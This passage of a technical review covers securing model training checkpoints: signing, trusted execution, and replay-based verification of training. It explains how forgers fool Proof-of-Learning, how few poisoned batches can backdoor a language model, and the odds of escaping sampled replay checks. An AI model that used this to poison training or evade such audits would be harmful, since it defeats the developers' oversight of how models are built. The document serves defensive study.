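Limiting outgoing traffic, or egress, gives defenders time to notice a theft. The 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 19 minutes to copy at 1 Gbit/s, about 31 hours at 10 Mbit/s and 13 days at 1 Mbit/s. A thief could cut these times to a quarter by rounding the weights to 4 bits, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat. The more capable attackers on RAND's scale can take months, so the limit helps only if someone is watching for slow, steady transfers.

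The limit also has to cover the storage itself. In a public cloud, someone with the right permissions can copy files from one customer's account to another without using the company's network. A bucket policy that blocks requests from outside the training network prevents this.

Teams should also practise restoring, because a backup may be unreadable or its key may be missing. In a useful drill, engineers restore a checkpoint to a separate set of machines, run a few steps and compare the loss with the original run's. They then try three bad checkpoints: one with a changed shard and a matching new hash, one with a missing file, and an old one with a valid signature. The restore process should reject all three. Jeon's experiment was essentially a large drill for accidents, and a team could adapt it to include an attacker who can write to the bucket.

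### Model signing

Developers can use an existing format for signed manifests. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the tool's file format. An OMS signature file lists every file in a model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The signature file is separate from the model, so signing doesn't alter the weights.

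CoSAI explains that if the weights, settings and tokenizer each had their own signature, instead of one signed list of hashes, files from different versions could be mixed without any check failing. Listing a separate hash for each file also lets a worker check only the files it needs.

A long-lived signing key is a tempting target for attackers, so the tool can also work without one. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, published by Sigstore, which runs the signing service, describes the process. The training job proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The service then adds the signature to a public log. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in the log, but someone has to check for it. Outsiders can also see when a company signs something, so a secretive developer may prefer a private installation, which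 OMS supports.

These tools are aimed mainly at finished models. Signing every checkpoint of a run would extend that use, although the format accepts any type of file.

CoSAI says that signing a model doesn't guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. If Tian altered the training software, as his former colleagues allege, the team would have signed the checkpoints without noticing the damage. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could change a model between the end of training and its release, but signing can't protect against anything that happened earlier.

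Signing protects users from a model altered by its distributor only if they check the signature, so CoSAI overstates the protection when it claims that signing completely eliminates this risk. A dishonest distributor could also supply an older signed version with a known flaw, which is a rollback attack on the public.

Google (2023) noted that signing a model leaves some questions about it unanswered, and recommended SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built. A similar record for a checkpoint could name the code, container image, dataset and previous checkpoint used to produce it. A signature on that record shows who made those claims, but the signer could still be mistaken or lying.

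### Training in a trusted execution environment

Some of the remaining risk comes from the people who run the machines. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2025) describes Citadel++, a system for organisations that want to train a model together without trusting each other or the cloud company. For example, a hospital might supply the data and a drug company the model.

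Each organisation encrypts what it contributes, uploads it to ordinary cloud storage and gives the key to a key service. Training takes place in trusted execution environments, whose memory the machine's operator can't read. The key service releases a key only after it receives an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code is running. If the code or the settings differ from what everyone agreed, the machine gets no key. After releasing a key, the service erases its own copy, so nobody can secretly start a second run on the same data.

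Ordinary attestation of a virtual machine typically covers only the first software to load, so the operator could load something else afterwards undetected. Citadel++ extends the check to the operating system and the rest of the software, and removes the usual ways of logging in.

Citadel++ also partly addresses the risk of an attacker compromising a job that is allowed to decrypt data. It runs the model owner's code in a sandbox that can communicate only with the trusted program that started it, so malicious code can read the training data but can't send it over the network. The trusted program adds noise to the gradients before passing them on, to stop the code from hiding private data in them.

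The cost depends on the size of the model:

| Test | What the comparison measures | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Citadel++, small network for handwritten digits | Adding the sandbox | 44.3% |
| Citadel++, fine-tuning a 12-layer language model | Adding the sandbox | 3.6% |
| Graphcore chip, smallest image model | Turning on the chip's protection | 58% |
| Graphcore chip, largest image model | Turning on the chip's protection | 3% |
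| AMD server processor, smallest and largest image models | Turning on the processor's protection | 8% and 14% |

The Citadel++ figures don't include the overhead of the hardware protection, because both sides of the comparison used it. The other figures come from Vaswani and colleagues, who attribute nearly all of their chip's slowdown to the way their prototype loaded keys. Their results came from a single Graphcore chip, and Citadel++'s GPU tests used one NVIDIA H100, so they provide little evidence about a run on thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange gradients.

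Chen and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. Trusted execution environments also leave the disk unprotected from rollback because, as Chu and colleagues point out, the hardware protects only memory. A run inside such an environment therefore still needs an outside record of its newest checkpoint.

### What official guidance asks for

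Government guidance covers most of these measures in general terms. In July 2024, the US standards agency NIST published SP 800-218A, a set of secure-development practices for generative AI. It recommends protecting model weights from unauthorised access and changes, with measures such as encryption, hashes and digital signatures. Checkpoints contain weights, so this guidance applies to them fairly directly. It is less clear how far it covers the optimizer state or a small file of random-number settings, though such a file can be just as dangerous if it is a pickle.

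In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends checking data with hashes, signing trusted revisions, encrypting data, controlling access to it and deleting it securely. The guidance covers data used to train and run AI systems, so teams have to adapt it to checkpoints themselves.

The official documents set goals, while Amazon's guide specifies the bucket and the ports. The table separates advice about checkpoints from advice about other things that also seems to apply to checkpoints.

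| Measure | Sources on checkpoints or other saved training state | Sources on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict and log access to storage | AWS | NIST on weights, NSA and partners on data |
| Save so that a crash does no harm | Jeon | Research on file systems |
| List the files and their hashes | Jeon, without a signature | CoSAI and Maruseac and colleagues on signed models |
| Encrypt | Vaswani and colleagues, MindSpore | NIST on weights, NSA and partners on data |
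| Keep a record of the newest state elsewhere | *MammothDP* | *Fidelius* on browser data |
| Use write-once storage, limit egress and practise restoring | None of the sources named here | General practice for backups and networks |

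## Using checkpoints to check how a model was trained

A signed manifest shows who saved a checkpoint, but an honest signer can unknowingly save the result of sabotaged training. A verifier can check the training itself by rerunning part of it. Suppose a run saved checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 10,250. The verifier loads the first, trains for 250 steps on the batches listed in the run's records, and compares the result with the second. If someone added examples, reversed the optimizer or edited the weights between those steps, the result should differ from the second checkpoint.

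The verifier needs the weights, the optimizer state, the random-number state, the original examples and a clean copy of the training software. A verifier who reuses the run's container image could miss an altered library, because the library would make the same changes again and the results would match.

### A signed record of the whole run

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposed an early version of this idea, in which the trainer puts the run's records into a hash tree. The trainer hashes each record, then hashes groups of those hashes together, and repeats the grouping until a single root hash remains. A signature on the root covers everything below it. In a tree that joins hashes in pairs, a trainer with 2,048 records can show that one of them belongs to the tree by revealing only 11 other hashes.

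The tree covers the model's design, the training method, a hash of every training example and, for each checkpoint, the weights, the step number and the list of examples used between it and the next checkpoint. The verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints and reruns the training in them. The trainer mustn't know in advance which intervals will be rerun, or they could cheat in the others without risk.

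If the verifier checks only a few intervals, a small change will probably go undetected. In one of Berghoff's examples, a run has 2,500 intervals, the trainer falsifies five and the verifier reruns 50. The verifier misses all five about 90% of the time.

A trainer can also fit a lot of tampering into one interval by lying about how many steps it contains, for example by recording 250 ordinary steps after running thousands on poisoned data. Berghoff considered having the verifier favour intervals where the weights moved unusually far, but a trainer who expects this can falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change out.

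Berghoff also assumed that the same data and settings always produce the same weights. On GPUs they usually don't.

### Proof-of-Learning and the need for a tolerance

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that can vary between machines and even between runs on one machine. Each difference is tiny, but the next training step starts from the slightly different result.

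Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how quickly the differences grow, as a percentage of the distance between two separately trained models. When they reran a single training step of a small image classifier, the weights were off by about 0.1%. When they reran the whole training from the same starting weights with the same batches, the weights were off by 95.5%. PyTorch's setting for reproducible arithmetic reduced this to 56.9%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

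Their procedure therefore checks short stretches and accepts small differences. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, the list of examples in each batch and signatures of the examples. The verifier reruns k steps from one saved checkpoint and accepts the next if:

distance(saved weights, rerun weights) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ has to be larger than the normal rounding error but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

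Jia and colleagues wanted to let people prove that they had trained a model, for example in a dispute with someone who had stolen it. A thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a very lucky random start, so the verifier also tests whether the first checkpoint looks random. On average, seven training steps were enough for a model to fail this test on one dataset, and a single step was enough on another. A trainer who starts from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too.

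To save computing, the verifier reruns only the intervals with the largest changes in each pass over the data, on the theory that a forger has to make a large change somewhere. Verification can still take a lot of computing. With 390 steps per pass, a checkpoint every 100 steps and one check per pass, the verifier repeats about 26% of the training.

The trainer can keep the data private until the verifier asks for it, but repeated checks eventually reveal most of it. If the verifier reruns a share f of each pass and the run makes E passes, the expected share of the dataset that the verifier sees is:

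1 − (1 − f)ᴱ

Revealing a random 1% of the data on each pass would reveal 87% of it over 200 passes. For a language model trained in a single pass, it would reveal only 1%.

### Forged training histories

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as training the model. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues forged proofs with less by exploiting the tolerance (*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, 2021).

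For example, suppose the stolen model has a single weight of 1.00, the forger's starting weight is 0 and δ is 0.01. The forger invents checkpoints at 0.009, 0.018, 0.027 and so on up to 1.00, then alters the training examples slightly so that training on them hardly changes the weight. When the verifier reruns the interval that starts at 0.018, the weight stays at about 0.018. The next checkpoint is 0.027, so the error is about 0.009, which is less than δ, and the interval passes. Every other interval passes for the same reason, although training never moved the weight from 0 to 1.

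For a real network, Zhang and colleagues drew random starting weights and rearranged them so that the largest was where the stolen model had its largest weight, the second largest was where it had its second largest, and so on. The starting weights still looked random but were closer to the stolen ones. The changes to the training images were invisible to the eye.

One version of the attack needs 31 gradient computations per forged step, while honest training needs one for each of its 78,000 steps. A forgery therefore needs fewer gradient computations than honest training if it has fewer than about 2,516 steps. In timed tests on the CIFAR-10 image set, forgeries with 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed verification and took less time than honest training. The attack also worked on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes from ImageNet, a larger image collection.

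The attack needs altered examples, so it fails if the verifier already has hashes of the real dataset. A company checking its own training would have those hashes if it had signed a list of approved data, but a court settling an ownership dispute might not.

Several of the researchers behind Proof-of-Learning then examined the attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that it depended on loose settings. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%. When Fang and colleagues cut both by a factor of ten, the attack no longer worked. The verifier should choose these settings, not the forger.

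This didn't make the method secure, because Fang and colleagues found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. One exploits the verifier's rule of rerunning only the intervals with the largest changes. The forger includes a few genuine intervals with large changes and falsifies the smaller ones. Choosing intervals at random after the trainer has signed the records would prevent the forger from steering the checks.

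They also proposed a tolerance that depends on how far the weights moved. The error must be smaller than both the change between the saved checkpoints and the change during the rerun. In the one-weight example, the rerun barely moves the weight, so almost no error is permitted and the forged interval fails the check. This rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, including their own. But they couldn't prove that it would stop every attack, because nobody has a precise model of how rounding errors behave during training. Nobody knows, either, whether someone who has the finished weights can always find a path to them that takes less computation than training.

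### What Training Witnesses records

A newer system avoids much of the rounding problem by replaying steps on the same machines moments after they happen. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, published in September, describe a program that runs beside the training software and produces a signed record of every weight update. For each update, the program:

1. records fingerprints of the current weights and optimizer state, and hashes of the batch
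2. lets the update run, then records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state
3. makes a random draw, calculated from the record so far, to decide whether to replay the update
4. if the draw selects it, reruns the update and compares the fingerprint of the weights, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight
5. signs the record, links it to the previous one and replaces the signing key.

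The draw comes after the fingerprints, so a trainer must commit to an altered update before learning whether the program will replay it. The replay uses a compiled copy of the training step that the trainer declared at the start. The program doesn't need an archive of checkpoints, because it can recover the old weights by subtracting the latest update from the new ones and keeps a temporary copy of the optimizer state.

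Later, a verifier checks the signatures, confirms that each update began where the previous one ended, and looks for the finished model's fingerprint in the record. A single processor core can do this. The record also contains a hash of every passage of a chosen length in the training text, so the verifier can search for a particular passage.

The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute, so it summarises them instead of hashing them all. Suppose a row has three weights and the summary is w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃. Changing any one weight changes the total. To keep the total the same, a cheat has to alter at least two weights, for example by adding 2 to w₁ and subtracting 1 from w₂. The real system uses many such sums per row. With l sums, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

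### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma swapped, added and removed training sequences, spreading the changes evenly over the run. They report that replaying 1% of updates is almost certain to detect changes in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. A previous method, which looks for signs that a model has memorised its declared data, couldn't reliably detect added sequences.

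They also directly changed the weights of a model with 100 million parameters. The fingerprint detected random changes almost every time. It missed some very small changes confined to one part of the model, but these barely affected the output. In a harder test, they trained the model to behave differently on chosen text while trying to keep the fingerprint the same. The fingerprint detected every attempt they reported.

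The performance tests covered models from 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters, usually on two GPUs. For the largest model, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more GPU memory. A 19% slowdown would add about 17 days and $5 million to a 90-day run on 4,096 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour. The actual slowdown could be higher or lower, because the breakdown of training time is different in a run of that size.

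Liu and Sharma acknowledge several limits:

- The recording program runs on the trainer's own machine. They assume that the trainer can't copy or alter its obfuscated code, which holds the signing keys. A trainer who extracted the keys could presumably sign a false history.
- The program shares a Python process with the trainer's code, and its protection against interference there is only "best-effort".
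- The system doesn't establish that the starting weights are clean.
- The security proof for the fingerprint assumes exact arithmetic, so its reliability with rounded numbers rests on the experiments.
- There has been no full professional security audit. Kimi K3, an AI model working as a coding agent, spent eight hours trying to forge a record and failed.

The first limit is the most serious, because the trainer is the person the system is supposed to check. A trusted execution environment would protect the signing keys better than obfuscated code does.

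### The chance of catching a change

If a verifier checks each interval with probability q, and someone has altered k of them, the chance of checking at least one altered interval is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each interval is independently selected for checking with probability q, and the check always recognises an altered interval, then the chance of detecting at least one alteration depends on how many intervals were altered. At q = 1%, it is 1% for one altered interval and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, for 100.

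In *Training Witnesses*, the 1% setting is the chance of replaying a single update, not a whole interval between saved checkpoints, so k counts altered updates. If someone alters all 250 updates between two checkpoints, the chance of detection is about 92%, but if they alter only one, it is 1%.

| Altered updates | Chance of detection if 1% are replayed | Share to replay for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
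| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 68% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.5% |
| 250 | 92% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.5% |

The row for four updates matters because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model with four fully poisoned batches. A trainer who did the same would have about a 96% chance of escaping a check of 1% of the updates. Liu and Sharma's results look much better because Liu and Sharma spread the poison over many updates.

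Even the 1% figure is too high for some changes. If someone alters the weights without changing the fingerprint or the optimizer state, a replay catches the change only if the one randomly chosen weight is among those altered. For a change to a tenth of the weights, the chance per update falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 such updates is less than 10%. The formal guarantee in *Training Witnesses* accounts for this, so it is weaker than the formula above. Poisoned batches are easier to catch because they normally also change Adam's averages, which the replay compares in full.

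Liu and Sharma overestimate how many complete training runs a cheat would need to get one past a 1% check. They suggest about 100, but a cheat who alters one update succeeds on the first attempt 99% of the time, and one who alters 100 updates needs fewer than three attempts on average. Liu and Sharma's rule that an abandoned run counts as a failure offers better protection. But large runs often rewind for innocent reasons, as K2-Horizon's did, so a verifier would need some way to tell a repair from a second attempt at cheating.

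Another approach limits what an attacker can achieve with a few altered updates. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) describes a system in which an untrusted GPU computes the gradients and a trusted execution environment applies them. One unlimited update could be enough to plant a backdoor, so the trusted code clips every gradient to a narrow range before applying it. It also reruns randomly chosen steps.

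In one CIFAR-10 setting, the gradient limit was 0.0005 and the learning rate was 0.1. With plain gradient descent, each step could move a weight by at most 0.00005, so moving it by 0.05 would take at least 1,000 altered steps. Checking 1% of the steps would almost certainly catch at least one of them. The system ran 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely inside the trusted environment. However, its tests used image classifiers, and such a tight limit might slow the training of a large language model.

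### Data that was already poisoned

Replay shows whether a run used the declared data in the declared way. If someone poisoned the data before the team approved it, the verifier trains on the same poisoned examples and gets the same weights. A complete rerun of the training could therefore leave all 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues undetected. Berghoff says verification has to be combined with separate methods for finding poisoned data, and Asvadishirehjini and colleagues assume that the data is clean.

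An exact record of the training data still helps after someone discovers poisoned documents, because the team can look up when the model was first trained on them and return to a checkpoint from before that step.

### Keeping checkpoints for an audit

A conventional audit, unlike the method in *Training Witnesses*, needs saved checkpoints. These must be complete, including the optimizer state, because the verifier can't reproduce the next update without it. Hashes alone aren't enough, because the weights from a rerun won't match exactly.

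The number of steps between checkpoints determines the cost of each check. For example, a 90-day run might take 450,000 steps on 4,096 GPUs at $3 an hour each. If the team keeps all 1,800 checkpoints, rerunning one interval of 250 steps takes about 72 minutes on the same cluster and costs about $15,000. Checking 1% of the intervals costs about $265,000. If the team keeps only 90 checkpoints, each interval is 5,000 steps long, so one check takes a full day and costs about $295,000. Rounding errors also build up over 20 times as many steps, so the check needs a looser tolerance.

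The closely spaced archive is more useful to auditors but also to a thief, who would get 1,800 full sets of weights and could search for private text by comparing many close pairs. The auditors also need the original examples, so the team may have to keep personal data that it would otherwise delete.

Differential privacy makes the conflict sharper, because the verifier can't reproduce a private training step exactly without the noise that protects the data.

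The record in *Training Witnesses* creates a privacy risk even without an archive. Someone with the record and a suspected passage can look up whether the run used that passage, whereas membership inference can give only a probable answer. This is useful for a public research model, but a hospital would have to keep the record confidential.

For most companies, the sensible compromise is probably to audit checkpoints early and delete them soon afterwards. Once a checkpoint's manifest is signed, the verifier can decide at random whether to rerun the interval before it, and finish any rerun before the team deletes the files. This wouldn't help with an investigation months later, like the one that Tian's former colleagues describe. For that, the team could keep a few randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, protected in the same way as its milestone checkpoints. It should choose each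 pair only after both checkpoints have been signed, so that an attacker can't find out which intervals will be kept and tamper only with the others.
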